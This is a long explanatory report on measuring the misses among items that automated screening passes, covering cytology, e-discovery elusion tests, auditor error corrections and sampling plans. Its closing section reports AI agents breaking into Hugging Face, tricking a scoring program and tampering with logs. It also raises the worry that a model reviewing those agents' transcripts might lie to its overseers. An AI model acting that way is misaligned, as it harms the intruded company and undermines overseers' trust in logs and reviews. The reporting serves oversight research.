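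The CDC considers rereading the whole set rarely worthwhile. After inspectors found serious deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory in 1993, the hospital reviewed almost 30,000 slides and found that the laboratory had been right on 99.4% of them. A random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained about 18 of the errors, enough to put the error rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.9%, but it would have missed the other 160 or so patients. A service that already has reason to believe its negatives are unsafe may have to reread them all or retest people, because an estimate does not help the individual patients.

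The 10% rule remains in place despite these criticisms. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the daily limit per person from 80 gynaecological slides to 100, but kept the requirement to re-examine 10% of each cytotechnologist's negatives.

### Machines that left some smears unread

At first, regulators let computers check only slides that a person had already read. That limit still applied to both PAPNET and AutoPap 300 QC in December 1997, according to the CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. AutoPap's maker, NeoPath, wanted the machine to clear some slides with no human reading, but an advisory panel to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the idea in September 1996. NeoPath then submitted results from about 31,500 more slides (*In Brief*, in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet), and the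 panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions (*NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*, also in The Gray Sheet).

The FDA approved this use in 1998. Under the approval text, reproduced in the beudamed device database, the system may mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, but it must also select at least 15% for a second manual reading. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated as high risk.

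Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a trial of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, in which the whole procedure produced fewer false negatives and false positives than existing practice. As with the MASAI trial, the result applies only to the procedure as a whole, because abnormalities found in the second readings could have offset any missed in the unread quarter.

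The 10% rule may not have filled that gap. Read literally, it applies only to cases that qualified people have interpreted as negative, which excludes slides that only the machine has examined. A laboratory that wanted a miss rate for those slides would have had to sample them separately.

AutoPap also failed to process 977 of the 9,665 specimens, about one in ten, in *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of specimens collected in 2000 and 2001. Twelve of the 977 were abnormal, so unprocessed slides could not safely be counted as negatives.

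*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that AutoPap stayed on the market under the name FocalPoint, while PAPNET disappeared from the United States. Other systems have kept a person involved with every slide. The FDA's documents on the ThinPrep Integrated Imager require a cytotechnologist or pathologist to review the fields that the machine selects on each one. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* explains that in the Netherlands, a technician who finds nothing in 22 selected fields can skip the rest of the slide. Most of the slide's area then goes unread, so an audit would need to include the parts that the machine did not select.

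Newer software has revived the idea of excluding whole slides. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, found that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal results, and suggests that most women with normal smears could be excluded from manual reading. But according to the CDC, more than 99% of negatives from ordinary manual screening also prove correct on rescreening.

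### The elusion test in legal document review

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers search large collections with keywords or with technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents that lawyers have already classified. The elusion test checks the documents the search did not select. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from the law firm Hunton, describes it as a review of a random sample from the "null set", the documents presumed irrelevant. The share found to be relevant is the elusion rate, which is the same as the false omission rate. Lawyers call sensitivity "recall".

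If a search has found *F* relevant documents and left *N* in the null set, and the elusion rate is *e*:

recall = *F* / (*F* + *e* × *N*)

Suppose a search has found 18,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000. The lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find three that are relevant. The exact binomial interval for the elusion rate gives a range for recall:

| | Elusion rate | Relevant documents left behind | Recall |
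|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.20% | 1,800 | 91% |
| Lower end of interval | 0.04% | about 370 | 98% |
| Upper end of interval | 0.58% | about 5,250 | 77% |

The elusion rate looks precise, with an interval less than 0.6 percentage points wide. Recall is much less certain, because a small change in the rate is multiplied by 900,000 documents.

A poor search can also have a low elusion rate. If the search had found only 1,800 relevant documents and missed 1,800 others, recall would be 50%, but the elusion rate would still be 0.2% and a sample of the negatives would look the same.

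Supporters value the test because it seems to need less reading than measuring recall directly. The e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) points out that estimating recall directly to within five percentage points takes about 400 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 40,000 documents to find that many. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, says that elusion testing is supplementing or even replacing direct measurement.

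The saving can be smaller than it appears. In the worked case, suppose the 18,000 found documents and the 900,000 discarded ones make up the whole collection. A random sample of 1,500 from the collection would contain about 32 relevant documents, of which the search would have found 29. That gives an interval for recall of 75% to 98%, hardly wider than the elusion test's. The width of both intervals depends on how many missed documents turn up in the sample, and here each method would find about three.

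Standard sample sizes make the problem worse. JD Supra's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample* criticises reading 383 documents just because the review software recommends that number for "95% confidence" and a 5% margin of error. In the worked case, a margin of five percentage points on the elusion rate would be 45,000 documents, more than twice as many as the search found. A sample of 383 would have a 46% chance of containing no relevant documents, even though 1,800 remained.

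The calculation also assumes that all 18,000 "found" documents are relevant and that the null set contains every missed document. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have classified as relevant and as irrelevant. Suppose reviewers had read and rejected another 50,000 documents, 4% of which were relevant. Including those 2,000 misses would lower the estimated recall from 91% to 83%.

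### How courts have treated the test

Judges asked for sampling before elusion tests became common. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), a federal court in Maryland held that parties should test the quality of their search method and be ready to explain why they chose it. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes the case.

The best-known ruling on elusion came in the 2018 *City of Rockford* case in Illinois. The two sides had agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about whether to sample the documents that contained none of the keywords, and the judge ordered the sample. According to the e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, he treated it as part of the reasonable effort that federal rules require and considered the burden proportionate. The decision was notable because lawyers had mostly used the test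 to check software, and the judge applied it to an ordinary keyword search.

In a later patent dispute over neck-worn fans, also in Illinois, the parties worked with a court-appointed special master on an order that required elusion testing. The law firm Sidley reports that the null set included both documents that matched no search term and documents that the producing side had read and judged irrelevant. This definition answers part of the ACEDS objection because the null set then includes any relevant documents that the reviewers wrongly rejected.

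Although the test is accepted, there is no agreed pass mark. Grossman (2021), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, wrote that no recognised body had set standards for technology-assisted review, and that lawyers still disagreed about when a result was acceptable. Hunton explains that in *City of Rockford* the producing side would hand over any relevant documents from the sample, and the other side could then ask for further searches. The parties would therefore see the result before they argued about how many misses were too many, and by then each side would know which answer it wanted.

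## Correcting for auditors who miss, and acting on what they find

A random audit counts only the misses that the auditor notices. People overlook the most when they read long runs of normal items, as auditors do, and even experienced readers differ widely in how much they catch. In the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, four radiologists working independently had sensitivities between 62% and 89%, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*. If auditors with similar sensitivities find four misses in a sample, the sample probably contained more.

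### Correcting the count

Suppose an auditor reads a sample of 5,000 negatives from a pile of 100,000 and finds four misses. If the auditor catches 70% of misses, and every reported miss is real, the best estimate is that the sample contained 4/0.7, or about 5.7 misses. This correction raises the estimated total for the pile from 80 misses to 114.

A sample in which the auditor finds no misses needs the same adjustment. If a perfect auditor reads 3,000 judgements and finds no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one miss in 1,000. If the auditor catches only 70% of misses, the bound rises to one in 700, and bringing it back to one in 1,000 takes about 4,280 readings with no misses found.

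Auditors also report some misses that aren't real. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both kinds of error in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the share of items that an imperfect test reports as positive. Here the "test" is the auditor, *Se* and *Sp* are the auditor's own sensitivity and specificity, and *p* is the true share of misses among the negatives:

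observed share = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the real misses that the auditor catches, and the second is the correct negatives that the auditor wrongly reports. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (observed share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

When misses are rare, a tiny change in specificity matters more than a large change in sensitivity. The table applies the formula to four reported misses in 5,000 negatives, with sensitivity fixed at 70%.

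| Auditor's specificity | False reports expected | Corrected number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5.7 |
| 99.98% | 1 | 4.3 |
| 99.95% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 99.9% | 5 | −1.4 |

The corrected number of misses can come out negative, which is impossible for a true count. This can happen by chance or because the assumed specificity is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates fell below zero on a dataset where the specificity was estimated from only three labelled items.

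Edwards and colleagues' own example has a similar weakness. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, the same kind of test had correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The correction cut the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from measuring specificity on only 32 uninfected people.

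An audit can mostly avoid this problem by having a second person or a definitive test confirm each reported miss before anyone counts it. With four reports, this takes very little time. But the second person may reject real misses, so the sensitivity in the formula should be that of the whole procedure, including the confirmation.

The correction doesn't help when the checker reports nothing, because zero divided by 70% is still zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects in them.

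The corrected figure needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the auditor's error rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly. An alternative is resampling, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used to correct for the errors of a classifier that had correctly identified 61 of 70 positives and 91 of 94 negatives. The researchers redrew their sample of papers 10,000 times, each time also redrawing the two error rates and recalculating the result. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. An auditor can do the same with the audit sample and a test of the auditor's own sensitivity.

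### Measuring the auditor with planted cases

A service can measure an auditor's sensitivity by adding negatives already known to be misses to the audit sample. Probe cases meant to keep readers alert work best with feedback, but in a measurement the auditor should not know how many planted cases there are or learn the score until the round is over. The planted cases must also look like the rest of the list, with the same format and dates.

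An auditor who finds 14 of 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. More planted cases narrow the interval:

| Planted cases found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Misses implied by four found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% | 4.5 to 8.8 |
| 35 of 50 | 55% to 82% | 4.9 to 7.2 |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | 5.1 to 6.7 |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% | 5.2 to 6.3 |

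The last column leaves out the sampling error in the four misses, which is larger. Finding four is compatible with an average of 1.1 to 10.2 per 5,000 negatives. Once a service has planted a few dozen cases, it will usually learn more by reading additional real negatives.

Planting too many cases also makes findings unusually common, so the auditor would probably miss a smaller share of them than usual. With 200 planted among 5,000 negatives, nearly 4% of the items would contain a finding, instead of about 0.1%. Planting 20 per quarter and combining the results over a year is safer, provided that the auditors and the type of material stay the same.

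Planted cases will usually be too easy, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high. A service knows only about the misses that somebody discovered, and obvious misses are the most likely to be discovered. Misses revealed by a later diagnosis make better planted cases than those another reader noticed, and they give a more reliable answer key. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that testing a judge against fallible human labels measures its agreement with the labeller, who may be wrong.

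The service should also count the results separately for each kind of finding. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information taken from published sources and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four irrelevant passages, but none of the entries swapped between rows or columns. An average of those scores would reflect the mix of errors more than the checker's ability.

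*From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that screens refrigerator compressors by vibration at the end of a production line. A trained reviewer checked the recordings of 200 units that the software had passed, reached a verdict on 195, and judged that 26 of those (13.3%) needed action. The same reviewer then took a blind test of 50 recordings. The test had an unusually good answer key, because half the recordings came from units with faults that had been physically built in. Leaving out undecided answers, the reviewer caught 19 of 21 faults but passed only 8 of 19 normal units.

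The 42% specificity cannot apply to ordinary units, because the reviewer would then have rejected 58% of them even if none were faulty. It was measured on recordings chosen to be especially difficult. For ordinary units, the researchers assumed a false-positive rate of 5% to 10%, which reduced the estimated share of faulty units from 13.3% to between 4% and 10%. A false-positive rate of 13.3% would reduce the estimate to zero, so the result depends heavily on a rate that nobody measured. A planted set should include normal items of ordinary difficulty as well as difficult ones, or the service should confirm every reported miss.

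### Using two auditors to estimate what both missed

A service with no known misses to plant can have two auditors read the same negatives without conferring. If both find *a* misses, one auditor alone finds *b*, and the other alone finds *c*, the estimated number that neither found is:

*b* × *c* / *a*

This method is called capture-recapture. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

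Suppose Ann finds ten misses, Ben finds nine, and six are on both lists. Ann found six of Ben's nine, which suggests that she catches two-thirds of all misses. The total would then be about 15, since ten is two-thirds of 15. Together they found 13, so about two remain, which matches the formula (4 × 3 / 6 = 2).

The method assumes that Ann is no more likely to find a miss that Ben found than one he didn't. This is rarely true, even when they work separately, because both will find the obvious misses. Suppose the sample contains 20 misses, ten obvious and ten subtle, and each auditor finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, 8.5 misses are found by both auditors, and each auditor finds another 2.5 alone. The formula gives an estimate of 0.7 misses remaining, but the true number is 6.5. It also puts each auditor's sensitivity at 77%, although the true figure is 55%.

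The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. Two lists alone cannot show how far it is from the truth because, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains, testing whether two sources depend on each other requires a third. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources of breast cancer cases, and different pairs gave estimated totals of 766, 814 and 958. The highest came from two sources in which a case on one list was less likely to be on the other, which pushes the estimate up. After combining those two lists, the researchers estimated a total of about 803.

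### Reading where the misses are likely to be

The simplest way to find more misses with the same number of readings is to read more of the negatives that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a system reports 100,000 negatives, 50 of which are misses, and 40 of those are among the 10,000 highest-scoring items. A service that can afford 3,000 readings might divide them in any of these ways:

| Plan | Read from the top 10,000 | Read from the other 90,000 | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Upper bound on misses in the other 90,000 if the sample from them is clean |
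|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 300 | about 2,700 | 1.5 | 40 | 100 |
| Mostly the top group | 2,000 | 1,000 | 8.1 | 32 | 270 |
| Most precise total | 1,200 | 1,800 | 5.0 | 28 | 150 |

Reading mostly from the top group finds about five times as many misses as a random sample. But it leaves only 1,000 readings for the other 90,000 items, and even if those readings find no misses, about 270 could remain. A manager should favour the top group to help as many affected people as possible, but read more of the rest if a regulator needs assurance that few misses remain.

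Misses from the two groups must be scaled up separately. The auditor read a fifth of the top group, so each miss found there represents five, while each miss found in the rest represents 90. Dividing the eight misses by the 3,000 readings would give a miss rate of 0.27%, more than five times the true rate of 0.05%.

The "most precise total" plan follows Neyman's rule, which allocates readings in proportion to the size of each group multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For misses, that standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the group's miss rate. The service has to run a pilot first to get a rough estimate of *p* for each group.

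*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) uses this rule to divide an audit between flagged and unflagged items. A language model had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The advertisements' text supported about 95% of the "remote" labels, but the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. An auditor who checked only the flagged advertisements would have found few errors and none of the missed jobs.

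Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items from both groups, divided further by how likely the model is to flag them. The rest of the audit goes to the groups where errors most affect the result. Neyman's rule would give no more readings to a group in which the pilot found no errors, even though the group's error rate is unknown. Farahat instead uses the rule-of-three bound as that group's error rate. In the largest unflagged group, 336 readings found no remote jobs, which still allows a rate of up to 0.9%, or up to about 250 of the group's 28,500 advertisements.

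In Farahat's simulations, Neyman's rule reduced the variance of his main estimate by 21% to 42% compared with a simpler allocation, but by only 6% to 19% after he improved the labels. Choosing carefully where to read helps the service more when the system misses more findings.

Flagged items are worth reading to check for false alarms or to calculate sensitivity, but they cannot contain misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how much reading an audit saves by leaving flagged items out. If a system reports 60% of all items as negative, showing that fewer than one item in 1,000 overall is a miss requires reading about 1,800 negatives, compared with about 3,000 items sampled from the whole set, provided the sample contains no misses.

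Services with several warning signs for each item can combine them into one ranking. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which studies errors in scientific databases, divides each of a record's suspicion scores by that score's flagging threshold, then ranks records by their largest result. This can reduce the number of records to check from 10,000 to a few hundred. Reviewers still need to check a random sample from the bottom of the ranking, because errors that raise no suspicion will be there.

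### Letting a second system choose

Another option is to run a different program over the same items and read only those on which the two programs disagree. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, using radiologists' reports rather than automated negatives. Software examined 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, extracted the findings from the written reports, and listed cases where it detected something important that was missing from the report.

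There were 5,289 such cases, 21.1% of the total. A radiologist employed by the software company dismissed all but 47, spending an average of about three seconds on each. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47 as clinically relevant: 25 possible nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where something other than air fills the lung. They rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was not clearly there.

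That is one confirmed miss per 151 disagreements, but the first review took less than five hours in total, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. The 35 misses are 0.14% of all the X-rays, but this is not the radiologists' miss rate, because nobody reread the 19,815 X-rays on which the software and the report agreed, or rechecked the 5,242 disagreements that the company's radiologist quickly dismissed. The software also checked for only a short list of findings, and it did not flag cases where the radiologist had described a tumour but called it harmless.

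To check automated negatives this way, a hospital needs a second system that makes different mistakes from the first. Topff and colleagues used the same image algorithm as ChestLink, the software that Plesner and colleagues tested for reporting normal films automatically. A hospital that clears films with ChestLink would therefore learn little about ChestLink's misses by running that algorithm again.

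Auditors bought from different companies may still miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for dental X-rays, explains that a model trained on human readers' labels may miss the same small or overlapping lesions as those readers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and compared which ones six automated reviewers caught. Correlations between reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so a second reviewer would catch some errors the first missed, but reviewers missed the same errors more often than chance would explain.

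Agreement between systems can be a bad sign. On Feng and colleagues' compressor line, two detectors often raised an alarm together because both reacted to knocks, rattles and corrupted recordings. Only 21% of their joint alarms were correct, compared with 40% for a third detector on its own. Two systems that both label an item "normal" may also share a weakness, so it is worth continuing to read a random sample of the negatives they agree on.

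### Waiting for a diagnosis

Following patients up is a more independent check. A hospital can link its negatives to a cancer registry and count the patients who were diagnosed with cancer within a fixed period. Diagnoses often come from a biopsy or another kind of scan, so they don't depend on anyone noticing the finding in the original image.

The disadvantage is that follow-up is slow. Breast screening programmes follow women for two or three years, and by then the software may have changed several times, so each negative result needs a record of the version and threshold that produced it.

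Some of the diagnosed patients will have had nothing visible on their original images. To find out how many, the service can mix those images with images from patients who stayed healthy and give them to readers who do not know the outcomes. A reader who knows that a patient later had cancer will easily interpret a faint shadow as the tumour.

Registries also miss cases, and two registries may miss the same ones. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how, when police and the labour inspectorate in Norway hear about a fatal accident at work, the doctor who completes the death certificate probably hears about it too. The records are therefore not independent, so comparing them would underestimate how many deaths both miss.

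Follow-up can also depend on what the system being checked has flagged. Doctors investigate patients with a flagged scan and often send the others home. If flagged items are more likely to get a definitive answer, performance figures based only on items with an answer will be distorted, a problem known as verification bias.

In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. Software flags 1,000 patients, all of whom get a definitive test. A random 5% of the 9,000 unflagged patients also get the test.

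| | All patients | Patients with a definitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Diseased and missed | 100 | 5 |
| Healthy and flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Healthy and reported negative | 8,900 | 445 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 42.6% |

The software appears to miss one case in 81 when it really misses one in five. Because doctors tested a random 5% of the negatives, the hospital can correct the figures by counting each tested negative 20 times, which restores the 100 misses. This would not work if doctors had tested the negatives with the worst symptoms, since those patients are more likely to have the disease.

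Farahat describes a study in which researchers drew 1,000 job advertisements at random but read only the 26 that a classifier had flagged. Nine of these had been flagged wrongly, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.9%, but the researchers could not tell how many the classifier had missed among the other 974. A later analysis of the same data assumed that the miss rate was also 0.9%, then doubled it as a check. In Farahat's own data, with a different model, the false-positive rate was about 1% and the miss rate was 55%.

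### What to do with a miss

When an audit finds a miss, the service first has to deal with the affected person or item. A patient may need to return for tests, or a lawyer may have to disclose a document. The service then has to find out whether the miss was isolated.

If the audit rule calls for a larger sample, the auditor should draw the additional items at random and keep them separate from any targeted search for similar cases.

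The cause determines what to do next:

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The item scored just below the threshold | A stored score close to the threshold | Consider a lower threshold; read old negatives in the same range of scores |
| The system does not recognise this kind of finding | Similar known cases also score low | Send such items to a person by another rule; search old negatives for the same kind |
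| Something was wrong with the input | Misses cluster by scanner, file type or date | Stop automatic negatives from that source; reread its items since the fault began |
| The system noticed the finding but did not pass it on | Notes or intermediate scores mention it | Repair the connection; search the old notes |

Lastly, a model can notice a fault without its note affecting the result, which is easy to overlook because it seems unlikely. In the ordering chatbot, the model that judged the conversations noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The form had no category for either, so the model filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Even correct categories would not have changed the results, because the final check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Zhang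 and colleagues conclude that the failure was mainly in how the notes were routed. A more capable model would have written better notes, but they still would have had no effect.

Farahat examined the missed job advertisements and found that many had no mention of remote work in their text and listed their location only as "United States". Counting every such advertisement as remote raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%.

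A pattern among a few misses can be a coincidence. If three of four misses come from a scanner that produced 5% of the negatives, the probability of that by chance is about one in 2,000. But somebody who also compared 19 other features, such as the day of the week and the patient's age, would have about a one in 100 chance of finding a pattern that unlikely by coincidence. The pattern is still a good reason to reread some of that scanner's negatives before blaming it.

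American laboratories look back through a patient's earlier smears after a serious diagnosis. An automated system can search more widely by retrieving all the negatives that share a feature with a missed case. The service should check that such a search retrieves known misses before relying on it.

If every miss scored just below the threshold, the service may want to lower it, but it then needs a new sample to show that the change worked. Or it can name several candidate thresholds before the audit and demand stronger evidence for each. By the method in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits*, showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for any of ten candidates takes about 5,300 clean readings below that threshold, instead of the 3,000 needed for a single threshold chosen in advance.

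The service should suspend automatic negatives if auditors find that the miss rate exceeds the limit, or if they find a dangerous miss that nobody can explain. The service can often limit the suspension to one scanner or type of document. Somebody then has to read the affected negatives, so the plan should name the readers and the person authorized to order the suspension.

Repairs can also fail later. After Zhang and colleagues' company fixed earlier faults in the chatbot, reviewers of another 160 conversations confirmed 14 more patterns of error, several of them old faults that had returned. The automated check again failed to flag them. A service should keep every confirmed miss and run them all through the system after each change.

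### When to audit again

A service should repeat the audit after any change that could alter the scores or the mix of items:

- a software update, including one that the supplier describes as minor
- a new threshold or a new definition of a finding
- new scanners, image settings, file formats or document templates
- a new site or a different group of patients or customers
- a cluster of complaints, overrides or late diagnoses

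Google's mammography system needed new thresholds in London partly because the X-ray machines had changed. Software can also change without an announcement, so it helps to keep a few hundred old items with their original scores and rerun them every week. If the software normally gives the same item the same score, a different score means the software has changed.

A simple chart can pick up other changes. Each week, plot the share of items that the system reports as negative, with a line at the average for a stable period and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If *p* is the average share and *n* the number of items per week, the limits are:

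*p* ± 3 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 2,000 items per week and an average of 60%, the limits are 56.7% and 63.3%. A week outside them calls for an investigation, and so does a run of eight weeks on the same side of the average. If nothing has changed, the chance of such a run in any given eight weeks is only one in 128.

Results vary more from week to week than the formula allows, because the mix of items changes. Feng and colleagues' software reports the share of units in its highest risk group. That share averages 0.7%, and a share of 1% or more prompts recalibration. Across nine production campaigns, it ranged from 0.24% to 1.85%, and two campaigns exceeded the limit. If a chart raises too many alarms, the service can base the limits on the variation it saw during the stable weeks.

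Each scanner or site should have its own chart. If one of ten scanners starts reporting 75% of its items as negative instead of 60%, the overall share rises only to 61.5%, well within the limits. On that scanner's own chart, with 200 items per week, the upper limit would be about 70%, so the change would be obvious.

The share of negatives can stay the same while the miss rate rises, so the service also needs a running total of misses from random audits. Monthly rates are of little use because most months will have no misses. Suppose auditors read 400 random negatives a month and normally find one miss in 2,000. They would expect 2.4 misses a year, and would find six or more by chance in only about 4% of years. An alarm set at six misses in a year would have a 92% chance of catching a fourfold rise in the miss rate, but only a 35% chance of catching a doubling. Detecting smaller changes reliably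 requires reading more negatives or counting misses over a longer period.

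## Checking automated reviews of AI transcripts and text

Organisations now use language models to review large amounts of text, including chatbot conversations, records another model has extracted from documents, and logs of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). The reviewing model reads each item, flags a few and passes the rest. A pass is a negative result, like a normal X-ray report, but researchers have counted the misses among passes far less often than among normal X-ray reports.

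### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. The researchers had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 very long transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

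The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript and no time for the messages. Their report calls a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

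They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were "not confident we would have detected it". Mother Jones reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's Hjalmar Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

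Unreliable reading distorts counts near zero the most. Platformer reports that an automated search found three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human, and that none alerted one. If the search missed many other examples, the agents were less uniform than this suggests. Even if it covered all 1,300 transcripts, and people then read a random 100 of those in which it had found nothing and also found no examples, nearly 40 more transcripts could still contain one.

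A small sample is more informative about common behaviour. Among 30 agent runs drawn at random, nine had at some point received tasks that traced back to one coordinating agent. The 95% interval of 15% to 49% is wide, but it is enough to show that this was not rare. Wijk and colleagues' classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories in one of their charts.

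A small fraction of the agents' communication and activity was missing from the data. The reviewing model had neither flagged nor passed this material, so checking a sample of what the model passed could not show what the missing material contained.

### Studies in which people read the passes

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for users mistreating chatbots. They used a list of word patterns and a moderation classifier, both simpler than a language model that reads whole conversations. Together, the two detectors flagged 4.96% of about 1.5 million user messages. One author then read 29 unflagged messages and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

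At that rate, the 1.42 million unflagged messages would contain about 197,000 misses, compared with 74,000 flags. Even the lower end of the interval gives about 78,000 misses. If every flag had been right, the detectors would have caught about 27% of the mistreatment, but many flags were wrong. A language model judged a sample of the word-list flags and upheld fewer than 40% of them.

These totals are rough because the 29 messages were not a simple random sample. The researchers drew 300 unflagged messages, but the author labelled only the first 29, which all came from one section of the dataset. Messages from the same section may resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests. Labelling all 300 would have narrowed the interval to about 10% to 18% if the miss rate had stayed the same. All four misses were requests or role-play that pressed the chatbot for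 content, so the sample gives little information about missed insults and threats.

The study also tested the language model's own negatives by having an author recheck some flags without seeing the model's verdicts. By the published counts, the model had rejected 76 of the rechecked flags on user messages, and the author thought six of those flags (8%) were right. The author disagreed with only one of the 13 flags that the model had upheld.

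A sample with no misses can also be less reassuring than it looks. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to extract 3,942 records of plastic-recycling experiments from 561 papers. A second model, the judge, compared each record with its paper and accepted 2,661.

The researchers first tested the judge on 296 records from papers for which they had reference data compiled by hand. A simpler program compared the same records with the reference data. People then read a random 49 of the records that both the judge and the program had accepted, and found every one correct. With no errors in 49 readings, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 6%. If that bound applied to the 2,661 accepted records, about 160 could be wrong.

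Strictly, it doesn't apply to the 2,661 records. The 49 had passed two checks, but the 2,661 had passed only the judge's check, because most of the papers had no reference data. When the judge and the simpler program disagreed in the test, people sided with the judge 43 times and with the program eight times. Some or all of those eight may have been faulty records that the judge had accepted. If all eight were, they would make up about 3% of the records it accepted in the test.

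Bin Javaid and colleagues recommend focusing human review "exclusively on records where the automated graders disagree". Reviewers would probably find more errors per record read, but they wouldn't learn how many errors the two graders share. The study's only direct evidence about shared errors comes from the 49 records on which the graders agreed.

The first model also made a "nothing found" judgement about whole papers when it extracted no records from 362 of the 1,026 it processed. The titles explained 160 of these, for example because the paper was about biological degradation, but about 202 remained unclassified. The researchers reran the 15 longest papers and concluded that they contained no experiments to extract. This sensibly tested whether length had caused the model to fail, but it doesn't show how many of the other papers contain missed experiments. The judge can't show this either,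 because it sees only the records the first model extracted.

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. When a scoring program did not accept an answer, a language model classified the reason: the answer was wrong, the dataset was at fault, or the program had failed to recognise a correct answer (an extraction error). This classifier labelled 3.2% of all 1,356 cases as extraction errors. One author relabelled 250 of the cases without seeing the classifier's output and found extraction errors in 15.2% of them, compared with the classifier's 2.4% for the same 250.

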